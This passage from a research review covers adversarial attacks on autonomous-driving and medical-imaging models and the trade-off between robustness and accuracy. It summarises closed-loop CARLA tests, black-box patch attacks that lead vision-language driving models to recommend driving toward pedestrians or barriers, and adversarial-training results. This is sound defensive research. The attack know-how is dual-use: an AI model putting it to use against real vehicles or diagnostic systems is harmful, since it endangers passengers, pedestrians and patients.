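| Interfuser, blur in every frame | 9.2% | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
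| Interfuser, blur in every 11th frame | 100% | 0 | 1 | 70 |

Transfuser scored close to zero under both continuous blur and strong interference. It crashed 11 times with the blur, while with the interference it got stuck after about three metres without hitting anything. Blurring one frame in 11, or about two per second, was enough to cause two collisions.

The individual scores are noisy, and each appears to come from a single run. Interfuser scored 100 under three of the nine interference settings, which is higher than its score without an attack. Transfuser also scored 100 with medium interference in every fourth frame, but only 21.6 when the interference was less frequent. The experiment is good evidence that occasional bad frames can cause crashes, but it doesn't reliably show which attack is worst.

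Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's smaller losses to a safety controller that limits the network's commands. In normal driving, however, the controller made Interfuser stop unnecessarily so often that it ran out of time before finishing the route.

Sahu and colleagues also built a detector that looks for inconsistencies between three overlapping cameras and between consecutive frames. On 4,450 test samples from a route not used in training, it identified every attack and raised no false alarms. But it had been trained on the same three attacks, and the attacker didn't try to evade it. In a separate analysis based only on clean images, the blurring attack partly stood out, while the other two looked much like normal driving. The detector might therefore miss a new attack. The car would also need a safe way to respond to an alarm, which they leave to future work.

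In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) tested SimLingo, which uses a vision-language model to choose driving actions. They ran it on ten CARLA routes from the Bench2Drive benchmark and attacked one frame in ten. Without the attack, SimLingo completed every route.

The simple gradient-sign attack let the car complete 42% of the route on average but caused the most collisions, at 2.7. An attack that shifted colours kept the car from moving, so it completed 0% of the route and had no collisions. The researchers' own attack, which was the hardest to see, allowed 17% completion with 1.5 collisions and sent the car off the road most often. Ranking the attacks by route completion alone would have made the colour-shifting attack look the worst.

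Zeng and colleagues' attack needs gradients from part of the target's network and takes about 6.7 seconds per image on a powerful graphics card, so an attacker couldn't compute it live for a moving car. They suggest preparing printed patterns in advance, but they did not test this.

### When the driving system answers in words

Other driving systems use vision-language models that describe the scene and recommend an action. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested three of them (Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD) in CARLA for *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026). They put a computed pattern on a bus shelter near a pedestrian crossing, and another on a billboard beside a highway with a concrete barrier on the right. The attacks were black-box and took about 6,000 queries per pattern.

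The researchers sampled a frame every half second and counted how often each model recommended accelerating toward the pedestrian or turning toward the barrier. This happened in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames with the pattern, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without it. The wrong advice lasted six to eight sampled frames in a row, or three to four seconds. At 30 km/h, the speed in the crossing test, a car travels about 25 metres in three seconds, but it could stop in 10 metres under the braking assumptions in the stopping-distance example.

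The highway timings are slightly inconsistent. The billboard became visible from about 80 metres, which a car at 85 km/h covers in 3.4 seconds. That is enough time for seven samples, but the reported average for LeapVAD was 7.8 consecutive samples.

A model could also detect a hazard and still recommend driving into it. Under attack, LeapVAD's output mentioned the barrier in 52.1% of highway frames but recommended turning toward it in 81.7%, so it must have done both in at least a third of frames. A test that checked only whether the model detected the barrier would understate the danger.

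A related study, *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025), tested each model's pattern on the other two models. The transferred attacks succeeded in 58% to 74% of frames, compared with 72% to 86% on the intended model. With only five trials per scenario, small differences between models mean little. For example, OmniDrive's own pattern succeeded 84.4% of the time at the crossing in this study but 71.8% in the other.

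These transfer rates are far higher than the 6.7% that Wang and colleagues measured when they tried to hide signs from commercial cars. The researchers who tested the three driving models attribute most of the models' vulnerability to their image-processing components, two of which have closely related designs. A commercial system may have less in common with any model an attacker can copy.

Both studies describe their tests as closed-loop, but they measured recommendations and don't report whether the car hit anything. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) used a measure even further from driving, counting an attack as successful if it sufficiently changed the words a model used to describe a recorded video. The success rate reached 96.5% on one model, but different words can describe the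 same scene correctly, and no vehicle acted on the descriptions.

### Separate modules and end-to-end driving

The boundary between the two designs is unclear. Sahu and colleagues call Transfuser end-to-end, while Zeng and colleagues class it as a modular form of end-to-end driving. Transfuser's network plans a path, and a conventional controller turns that path into steering and braking.

Separate modules give engineers places to catch an error. A tracker can ignore a brief miss, and a planner can brake for anything in the road, even if the detector has misclassified it. An attack can therefore fool the detector without changing how the car drives. But these checks follow fixed rules, and an attacker who understands them can make three bad frames cause two seconds of error.

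An end-to-end system may have no list of tracked objects to check, so engineers have to judge an attack by how the car drives. Interfuser shows that they can still add a separate safety controller. None of these experiments ran the same attack on both designs in closed loop, so it remains unclear which is harder to attack.

### Different kinds of harm

A collision is the most obvious harm, and its severity depends on the speed at impact and on what the car hits. Needless emergency braking also endangers the people behind. If a driver follows 11 metres behind at 40 km/h and takes 1.5 seconds to react, their car travels about 17 metres before it starts to brake. If both cars brake equally hard, the second will hit the first.

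A stalled car usually does less harm, but cars in a robotaxi fleet share software. A pattern that stops one of them at a busy junction might stop every other car from the fleet that passes, trapping passengers or blocking an ambulance. This risk is plausible but hasn't been measured, because the simulations tested only one car at a time.

Breaking a traffic rule may cause no injury. Interfuser ran a red light under occasional blur but finished its route without a collision. At another moment, the same mistake could have put it in the path of crossing traffic.

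### Attacks on public roads

In an evasion attack, an automated car stops for something that isn't there or drives on because it has misread something that is. Someone who deliberately stops a robotaxi by standing in front of it or putting a traffic cone on its bonnet is obstructing it, not carrying out an evasion attack, because the sensors detect a real object and stopping is the right response.

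Simulations and recorded video can't show how often anyone attempts evasion on public roads. The lack of prominent driving cases in NIST's taxonomy can't show this either, because the taxonomy is not an accident register. An attack could also be hard to recognise afterwards, because cars sometimes miss signs or brake needlessly without an attacker, and the stickers or laser may be gone before anyone investigates. To distinguish an attack from an ordinary error, investigators would need the stored sensor data and, if they found a suspicious object, a repeat test with and without it.

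## Why resisting attacks can lower ordinary accuracy

A developer who doesn't know how often attacks happen can still use adversarial training to make a model more resistant to them, but this usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Nearly all the inputs to a diagnostic model or a self-driving car are ordinary, so it matters whether this loss is unavoidable or just a shortcoming of current training methods.

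### Training on the worst input

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to make the average loss on the training images as small as possible. Adversarial training puts the attacker's problem inside that task. Mądry and colleagues write the result as a nested problem:

minimise over θ: the average over training images of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

For each batch of training images, the inner step runs a PGD attack, which searches for the permitted changes that most increase the current model's loss. The outer step adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the loss on those attacked images, which keep their correct labels. The adjusted model has different weaknesses, so PGD has to search again for the next batch.

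These searches take most of the computing time. A network calculates its output in a forward pass and the gradients in a backward pass, and ordinary training needs one of each per batch, according to *SORA* (2026). Ten steps of PGD add ten more of each, so training takes roughly 11 times as long. Mądry and colleagues also found that a network needs much more capacity to resist strong attacks than to classify ordinary images, and a larger network requires more computation each time it runs.

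Newer methods reduce training time. The method in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attacks only selected training images. On a dataset of small images in 200 classes, this cut training from 230 to 114 minutes and gave higher robust accuracy than attacking every image. For handwritten digits, researchers usually train with 40 PGD steps, but the method in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) takes about as long as three steps.

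A developer pays for training once, but lower accuracy affects patients and passengers for as long as the model is in use. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a simple artificial task in which even a developer with unlimited computing power and data could not avoid the loss of accuracy.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

In this task, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean η × y and variance 1, where η (eta) is small.

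Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.04. The strong feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time, and a single weak feature does so only 51.6% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 weak features cancels most of their random variation, so the sign of the average is right more than 99.99% of the time. A classifier trained in the ordinary way therefore relies on the weak features.

An attacker who can change each feature by 0.08 can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.04 to −0.04, or from −0.04 to 0.04. The average then gives the wrong label more than 99.99% of the time. The same change barely affects the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1.

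Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can escape this problem, however complex it is. If a classifier has a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

Here δ is the share of ordinary inputs that the classifier gets wrong, not a change to an input. With p = 0.95, the fraction p / (1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has δ = 0.01, so its robust accuracy is at most 19 × 0.01, or 19%.

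Out of 100 ordinary inputs, the strong feature is wrong on 5, and a classifier with 99% accuracy can make only one mistake. It must therefore follow the weak features on at least 4 of those 5. The attacker creates the same conflict on the other 95 inputs by reversing the weak features and leaving the strong one correct. The classifier can't distinguish these inputs from ordinary ones where the strong feature is wrong, so it again follows the weak features at least 80% of the time, which now gives the wrong label. It gets at most 20% of the 95 inputs right, which is 19. The remaining 5 inputs can't raise that maximum, because both kinds of feature point to the wrong label.

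Each percentage point of clean accuracy given up raises the ceiling on robust accuracy by 19 points. At 96% clean accuracy, the ceiling is 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, the ceiling is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that adversarially training a simple linear classifier produces this solution. In this artificial task, losing less than five points of clean accuracy raises robust accuracy from under 1% to 95%, which is a very good trade if attacks are at all common.

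The theorem applies only if the perturbation budget is at least 2η, because the attacker has to move the weak features from one class's mean to the other's. With a budget of 0.02 in the example, the average of the weak features would still indicate the right label about 98% of the time, so a classifier could be both accurate and robust. The theorem therefore applies to medical or road images only if they contain patterns that are useful but weak enough for a realistic attacker to reverse.

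### Useful patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found such patterns in standard image collections. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. A feature is useful if y × f(x), where y is the label, is positive on average, which means the feature tends to agree with the label. It is robust if this average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input. A nonrobust feature is useful on ordinary inputs, but its average does not stay positive under such an attack.

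To find out how useful nonrobust features are, the researchers trained a model on pictures whose labels looked wrong. They chose a random class for each CIFAR-10 picture, added a tiny perturbation that made an ordinary model assign the picture to that class, and relabelled it to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "ship". A new model trained only on these pictures correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary test pictures, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

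In a second version, the new label depended on the old one, so every dog might be relabelled as a cat. Learning from the visible features would now lead the model to wrong answers on ordinary test pictures, but it still got 43.7% of them right. This is stronger evidence because any traces of visible features in the perturbations would have lowered the score, whereas in the first version they could have raised it slightly.

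Discarding nonrobust features lowers accuracy because test images usually come from the same source as the training images. When they do, a faint texture that accompanies a disease in the training scans also accompanies it in the test scans, so a model that ignores the texture loses useful information. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that such patterns may help explain why models outscore people on some benchmarks.

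The loss of accuracy could be smaller in a hospital that uses a different scanner, because some faint patterns might not be present in its images. A standard test would then overstate the loss in use. This is plausible for patterns that come from the equipment, but not for faint signs of the disease itself.

### Ordinary error, boundary error and TRADES

A developer who accepts that robustness has a price still has to choose how much to pay. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by splitting the mistakes that a model makes under attack into two parts:

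robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

Ordinary error is the share of inputs that the model misclassifies without an attack. Boundary error is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly but that lie close enough to the boundary between two classes for a permitted change to push them across. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard has a measured robust error of 24.7%, made up of 6.4% ordinary error and 18.3% boundary error.

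Reducing errors on attacked inputs can increase errors on ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example in which each input is a number between 0 and 1 and the label alternates in stripes as wide as the perturbation budget. A perfect classifier gets every ordinary input right but every attacked input wrong, because an attacker can always move the input into the next stripe. A classifier that always answers "positive" is more robust because attacks can't change its answer, but it is useless because it ignores the input and gets only half of the answers right.

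Their training method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term:

minimise the average of [ L(f(x), y) + β × the maximum of D(f(x), f(x + δ)) over permitted δ ]

Here f(x) is the list of probabilities the model assigns to the possible labels. The first term is the ordinary loss, which rewards correct answers on unaltered images. In the second term, D measures how much the worst perturbation changes these probabilities. This term compares the model's output on the attacked image with its output on the unaltered image, so it rewards consistency whether or not the answer is right. Standard adversarial training compares the attacked output with the correct label instead.

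The weight β (beta), which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, controls how much consistency counts in training. When β is zero, the method is ordinary training. When β is extremely large, the lowest training loss can come from giving every input the same answer. Such a model is completely consistent, as *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) points out, but can be no more accurate than guessing.

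Between these extremes, each added point of robust accuracy takes a larger loss of clean accuracy as β rises. In a CIFAR-10 test, Zhang and colleagues found that increasing β from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 18.2 points. Increasing it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised robust accuracy by only 6.0. On handwritten digits, which are easier to tell apart, clean accuracy hardly changed.

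A developer who picks β with a weak test attack may choose badly. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained models on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. One model trained with β = 3 kept 28.7% accuracy under PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. Every model they trained with β = 1 looked far more robust under PGD than under a black-box attack, compared with at most one in ten with β = 6. A low β can therefore seem to give robustness with little loss of ordinary accuracy, when a better attack would show that the robustness is false. The CIFAR-10 figures also come from PGD and could be inflated in the same way, although this is less likely with ten classes than with a hundred.

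### Whether an accurate and robust classifier can exist

TRADES helps a developer choose a compromise between accuracy and robustness, but it doesn't show that every task requires one. Ilyas and colleagues describe a case in which ordinary training picks a nonrobust classifier even though a perfectly accurate and robust one exists. Researchers disagree about whether tasks with real images resemble this case or require a compromise.

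Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on real images. They measured the distance between images of different classes as the largest difference at any single pixel. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes were 0.212 apart on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, while attacks are usually limited to changing each pixel by at most 0.031. Classes in three other image collections were also well separated once the researchers set aside a few duplicates and very noisy images.

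They then proved that separation makes a perfect classifier possible. Suppose every image of one class is at least 2r from every image of any other. An image that an attacker moves by less than r remains closer to its own class than to any other, so a classifier that picks the nearest class is right with or without the attack. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual attack budget.

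The proof is sound, but building this classifier would require every possible image of each class, not just a training set. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured separation only between the images they had. The test sets contained no nearly identical images from different classes, so they think such images must be rare and conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

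The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues shows that wide gaps between the images in a collection don't rule out an unavoidable trade-off. With 10,000 weak features, two examples from opposite classes will practically always differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, over 30 times the attacker's budget of 0.08. Even a very large dataset would therefore pass the separation test easily. Yet by the theorem, no classifier with 99% clean accuracy can exceed 19% robust accuracy on new examples.

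Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) argue in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, because human vision is both. Researchers usually choose perturbations too small for people to notice. The argument is convincing for dogs and stop signs, which people recognise almost perfectly, but less convincing for a scan whose correct label comes from a biopsy, because doctors sometimes misread such scans. If a model outperforms doctors by using patterns they can't see, human vision doesn't prove that a robust model could do equally well.

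Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, attribute the trade-off between robustness and accuracy to the way researchers define robustness. Suppose that 50% of moles with a certain appearance are malignant, and 60% of those that look very slightly different. The standard definition requires a model to give the same probabilities for every image within the budget, so it penalises a model for changing its answer from 50% to 60%. Even a model that always gave the true probabilities would not count as perfectly robust. Pang and colleagues instead compare the model's output on each altered image with the true probabilities for that image. Under their definition, the most accurate model is also the most robust.

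This new definition resolves an inconsistency in how models learn probabilities, but it can also count harmful errors as correct. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, an input with reversed weak features looks like a typical member of the other class, so the definition would count the fooled model's answer as correct, even though altering a patient's scan doesn't change the patient's disease. When Pang and colleagues test their models, they avoid this problem by assuming that the correct label never changes within the budget, and they measure robust accuracy in the usual way.

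Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, studied classifiers that can draw a boundary of any shape between two classes. They proved that the best robust classifier's boundary stays close to the most accurate classifier's. The distance is at most a constant times the attack budget ε if the accurate boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it has corners. Halving the budget therefore halves the limit for smooth boundaries and lowers it by about 29% for boundaries with corners.

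The result doesn't directly limit the loss of accuracy, which also depends on how many inputs lie between the two boundaries. It is compatible with the earlier theorem by Tsipras and colleagues because that theorem applies only when the budget is large compared with the weak features, while the new result mainly shows that the loss disappears as the budget shrinks. The new proof also requires features that vary smoothly, whereas the strong feature in the earlier task takes only two values. The earlier theorem covers any classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe it as one about linear classifiers.

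Another result shows that the loss of accuracy can remain even with unlimited data. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a simplified network that separates two classes of normally distributed data. Depending on the structure of the data, adversarial training either lowers clean accuracy by a fixed amount or does not lower it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a broad account of deep learning theory, also says only that the trade-off exists for some kinds of data. No theorem yet shows whether those kinds include medical scans or road scenes.

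### What limits present training

Even if a perfect classifier exists, current methods may not find it. Yang and colleagues found that a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 had 93% robust accuracy on its training images but only 44% on new ones. The network had enough capacity to resist attacks on the training images, so the problem was generalisation.

Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, partly closed this gap. On photographs of house numbers, adding dropout to TRADES raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. At least some of the loss therefore came from the training method. But an ordinarily trained network with dropout still had higher clean accuracy, at 96.7%.

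Limited data may explain part of the remaining loss. Raghunathan and colleagues show that extra training examples can make a model worse even when every label is correct. In a simplified version of their example, there are two inputs, and the true output always equals the first. With no data, the model gives both inputs a weight of zero. It is then trained on one example in which both inputs and the output are 1. Many pairs of weights fit this example, and the training method picks the smallest, 0.5 and 0.5.

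The first weight is now closer to its true value of 1, but the second has moved away from its true value of 0. If the second input has more than three times the variance of the first, the average squared error goes up. Adversarial training can raise error in a similar way, because it forces a model to fit many altered copies of the same few images. With enough varied data, the model in this example would learn both weights correctly, which would remove the extra error.

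On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of clean accuracy shrank as they added labelled training images. Tsipras and colleagues had instead found, most clearly on handwritten digits, that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images but lowered it with the full collection. With few images, the altered copies worked as useful extra data. These experiments cover different tasks and limited amounts of data, so neither trend shows what would happen with unlimited data.

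The kind of data may matter as well as the amount. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proves for a simple model that adding hard training examples raises clean accuracy on hard test inputs but lowers robust accuracy on them. In medicine, a developer may be reluctant to leave out hard cases, since doctors often want help with those most.

Changing the loss function helps a little. When Pang and colleagues replaced the usual measure of difference in TRADES with squared error, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 81.5% to 83.5%, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 49.1% to 49.4%. They accept that even under their own definition of robustness, some trade-off remains in practice when data are limited.

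Robust self-training addresses the shortage of data more directly. An ordinarily trained model first labels many unlabelled images, and a second model then learns to match those labels on both the original and the attacked images. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this removes the trade-off in linear regression without noise. On CIFAR-10, it improved both clean and robust accuracy over standard adversarial training, whatever the number of labelled images. The method could suit hospitals, which often have many more scans than expert labels. However, the proof assumes that the input fully determines the correct output, and specialists often disagree about borderline scans.

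## How much accuracy is lost in practice

Developers have to measure how much clean accuracy a model must lose to resist attacks on real images, because theory doesn't settle it. Papers on robust models (models trained to resist attacks) usually report clean and robust accuracy, but not a standard model's accuracy on the same task. Bunzel looked up that missing figure for 186 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard. The average loss in clean accuracy was between 3.5 and 29.5 percentage points, depending on the images, the attack and the standard model used for comparison.

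### Why the baseline matters

The most robust CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. The best standard model has 99.5% clean accuracy. Out of 10,000 ordinary test pictures, the robust model therefore gets 640 wrong and the standard model gets 50 wrong.

Part of that difference comes from the two models' different designs rather than from adversarial training, so Bunzel also compared each robust model with a standard model of the same or a similar design. Nobody seems to have published a score for a standard version of this unusually large network. For a closely related one, Bunzel substitutes a smaller network that scores 95.34%. With that substitute here, the loss would be 1.7 points instead of 5.9, and the standard model would make 466 mistakes instead of 50.

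The table shows the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points. Three of the four budgets limit the change to each pixel. The other limits the overall change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

| Images and budget | Robust models | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Loss against the best standard model | Loss against a matched design | Loss where the match is exact |
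|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 overall | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The best estimate, from the matched designs, is that adversarial training itself lowers accuracy by 3.5 to 17.5 points on average. However, 94 of the 184 matches are approximate. The ImageNet figure of 8.5 points is the most dependable because all 30 of its matches are exact, while CIFAR-100 has only ten exact matches.

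Even comparisons between exactly matched robust and standard models may understate the loss. For ImageNet, Bunzel used standard networks trained with their original recipes, although newer recipes exist. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models had extra training data, which the matched standard models probably lacked. One robust ImageNet model beat its standard match by 0.39 points, more likely because of better training than because of any benefit from resisting attacks.

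The average clean accuracy of robust models on ImageNet rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024, the latest year on the leaderboard. The best standard model improved more slowly, from 87.5% to 91.0%.

### Tissue slides and retinal scans

In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of approximate matches by training a standard and a robust network of the same design on each of five public collections. These contained tissue slides, retinal scans, chest X-rays, CT slices of organs and breast ultrasound images, respectively. They tuned the training settings for both networks. They trained the robust networks with TRADES, at a β of 5 and a budget of 4/255, and tested them with AutoAttack at the same budget.

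Accuracy was measured as balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, so a common diagnosis doesn't count for more than a rare one. The networks were also tested on images artificially degraded by changes such as blur, noise, altered contrast and heavy compression.

| Images | Model | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Degraded images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Standard | 88.55% | About 0% | 24.89% |
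| Tissue slides | Robust | 76.08% | 57.45% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans | Standard | 82.90% | About 0% | 27.72% |
| Retinal scans | Robust | 72.60% | 59.00% | 60.90% |

On tissue slides, the robust model misclassified 24 of every 100 ordinary images, compared with 11 for the standard model. Across all five collections, the loss in accuracy ranged from 2 to 12 percentage points. Under attack, robust models kept 73.85% accuracy on chest X-rays, 67.88% on CT slices and 64.79% on ultrasound images.

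Mouton and colleagues also repeated Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment on these images. A network that could learn only from nonrobust features reached 59.24% accuracy on ordinary tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. Medical images therefore contain useful nonrobust features.

The results on degraded images give a hospital a reason to consider a robust model even if it expects no attacks. The standard model scored 27.72% on degraded retinal scans, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. The robust models did better than the standard model on every dataset except chest X-rays. The network trained only on nonrobust features also performed well on degraded X-rays, so those features may withstand degradation better in X-rays than in other images.

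A new scanner or a different group of patients might not have the same effect as these artificial changes. Noise, for example, is a small change spread over the whole image, much like the attacks the robust networks were trained on. Mouton and colleagues also point out that they didn't train the standard networks on degraded images. Doing so might have reduced the difference, and a hospital worried only about image quality could try it first.

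The images were also only 32 × 32 pixels. The same perturbation budget would allow a much stronger attack on a full-size scan, and a model made to resist that attack would probably lose more accuracy.

### A smaller loss in a medical vision-language model

*SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy loss of less than three points. The researchers adapted Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model, to answer multiple-choice questions about eight kinds of medical image. They trained it on 71,333 image-question pairs and tested it on 17,662. The model first learned from example answers, then went through reinforcement learning, in which a second model scored the quality of its written reasoning. For SafeMed-R1, they added attacked images to both stages.

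| Version | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons before answering | Without attacks | 94.25% | 25.14% |
| Reasons before answering | SafeMed-R1 | 91.47% | 84.45% |
| Answers directly | Without attacks | 95.43% | 26.07% |
| Answers directly | SafeMed-R1 | 92.77% | 82.27% |

The version that reasons first lost 2.8 points of clean accuracy on average. Its accuracy fell from 96.93% to 90.05% on ultrasound images but rose from 90.57% to 93.68% on photographs of the retina.

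The reported accuracy under attack is probably too high. White-box PGD usually drives an undefended classifier's accuracy close to zero, as it did in most of the earlier medical experiments. In Pramana and colleagues' tests, it left the undefended models at about 25%, roughly what guessing among four answers would give, and the original Qwen model, before any medical training, still scored 59.5%. The attack therefore probably didn't find the worst permitted changes. Pramana and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only PGD on images and didn't try adaptive attacks or attacks on the text. The measured loss of clean accuracy is more reliable, but it may only show how much accuracy is lost by defending against a fairly weak attack.

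### Object detectors for driving

Few comparable measurements exist for driving, and they use different tasks and scores. The review *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (2025) describes adversarial training as the most effective defence in experiments, but says that it lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs and that accuracy under attack remains modest.

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison, using YOLO, a fast object detector. The measure was mean average precision (mAP), which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. On everyday photographs, the standard detector scored 56.2 out of 100, and a version trained on images of stop signs with attack patches scored 53.9, a loss of 2.3 points.

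That small loss brought narrow protection. The table shows how often patches made the detector miss, mislabel or badly misplace an object. The ranges cover four kinds of patch for stop signs and two for each of the other objects. The last column shows AdROD, the researchers' own defence, which needs no attacked images for training.

| Object with a patch | Standard detector | Trained on stop-sign patches | AdROD |
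|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 38–85% | 9–19% | 15–22% |
| Person | 59–69% | 65–68% | 9–17% |
| Traffic light | 44–73% | 23–48% | 10–20% |
| Car | 87–91% | 50–61% | 25–29% |

Training on patches for stop signs did almost nothing to protect the detection of people. A carmaker would have to train the detector on patches for every important object, and the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy would be lost by doing so. The photographs also include many objects that have little to do with driving, so a loss of 2.3 points across all of them is weak evidence of how much accuracy the detector lost on distant pedestrians.

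AdROD uses random numbers to generate ten slightly different detectors for each frame, and each detector works on its own scrambled version of the image, so an attacker can't know in advance exactly which detectors a patch has to fool. Its mAP was 54.1, about the same as the adversarially trained detector's, but it protected all four kinds of object. The most successful adaptive attack, in which the attacker knew how AdROD generates its detectors but not the random numbers, raised the success rate on stop signs only from 19.5% to 25.7%.

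AdROD's main drawback is the computing time it needs. On a small computer suited to vehicles, it processed 5.4 frames per second, compared with 66.9 for a single ordinary detector. A second version runs the extra detectors only when a tracked object suddenly disappears. It ran at nearly normal speed without an attack and averaged 13.9 frames per second during one.

In simulation, neither version missed a stop sign with a patch at speeds up to 35 km/h. In recordings from a real vehicle at 20 km/h, the patches still succeeded in 22% to 35% of frames, compared with 72% to 76% without the defence.

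Other methods change the detector's internal design. According to *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), one such detector, RobustDet, scores higher than two adversarially trained detectors on both ordinary and attacked images but still loses at least 20 points of mAP under attack.

### Estimating distance and location

OpenPilot, a commercially used driver-assistance system, uses a model to estimate the distance to the car ahead. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) retrained that model on a mixture of attacks. For cars within 20 metres, this reduced the average error under a strong gradient attack from 34.45 metres to 5.84 metres.

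Chen and colleagues don't report how the retrained model did on unaltered images. The closest substitute is its performance on images with random noise, which had hardly affected the original model. For cars 60 to 80 metres away, noise caused an average error of 0.14 metres before retraining and −43.04 metres after, so the retrained model placed those cars far too close. A car using such an estimate might brake for no reason.

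The researchers suggest that training favoured nearby cars over distant ones. But the three attacks caused average errors of less than 1.5 metres at the same long range, so a general loss of accuracy at a distance doesn't fully explain the result. The experiment needs repeating before anyone treats this result as typical of adversarial training.

Chen and colleagues also found in stop-sign tests that training a model on one attack can make it less accurate on images altered in other ways. After training on sticker attacks, a YOLO detector's mAP fell from 70.5 to 55.1 on images with random noise, and from 72.7 to 40.8 under the gradient-sign attack. The OpenPilot model also finds lane lines and plans the car's path, but they measured only distance, so the effect on steering is unknown.

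The largest losses were in place recognition, which estimates where a car or robot is by finding the most similar picture in a database of known locations. Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026), in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, measured how often the closest match showed the right place. Averaged over four test collections, a standard model called SuperVLAD was right 84.2% of the time on clean images and 0% of the time under attack with a budget of 2/255. Adversarial training raised its accuracy under attack to 46.4% but lowered its accuracy on clean images to 61.7%.

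The loss in accuracy depended strongly on the dataset. It was 5.5 points on one collection of city images but 34.9 on Nordland, which shows the same route in different seasons. This seems to contradict the results of Mouton and colleagues, whose robust models usually performed better on changed images.

One likely reason is that the two groups started from different networks. SuperVLAD builds on a network already trained on a huge variety of images, and further training on city pictures can erase some of what it learned. Even without attacks, such training lowered the model's score on Nordland by 6.5 points. The medical networks were trained from scratch, so they had no earlier training to lose. The changes in the images also differed, since a snowy landscape isn't just a degraded version of a summer one.

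### Methods that narrow the gap

Kira and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy by keeping the retrained model's outputs close to the original's. A place-recognition model turns each image into a long list of numbers, and similar lists indicate similar places. During training, the new method compares the retrained model's list for an attacked image with the original model's list for the same image without the attack, and adds a penalty that grows with the distance between them. The retrained model learns to ignore the attack while keeping much of what the original learned.

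| SuperVLAD version | Clean | Budget of 2/255 | Budget of 4/255 |
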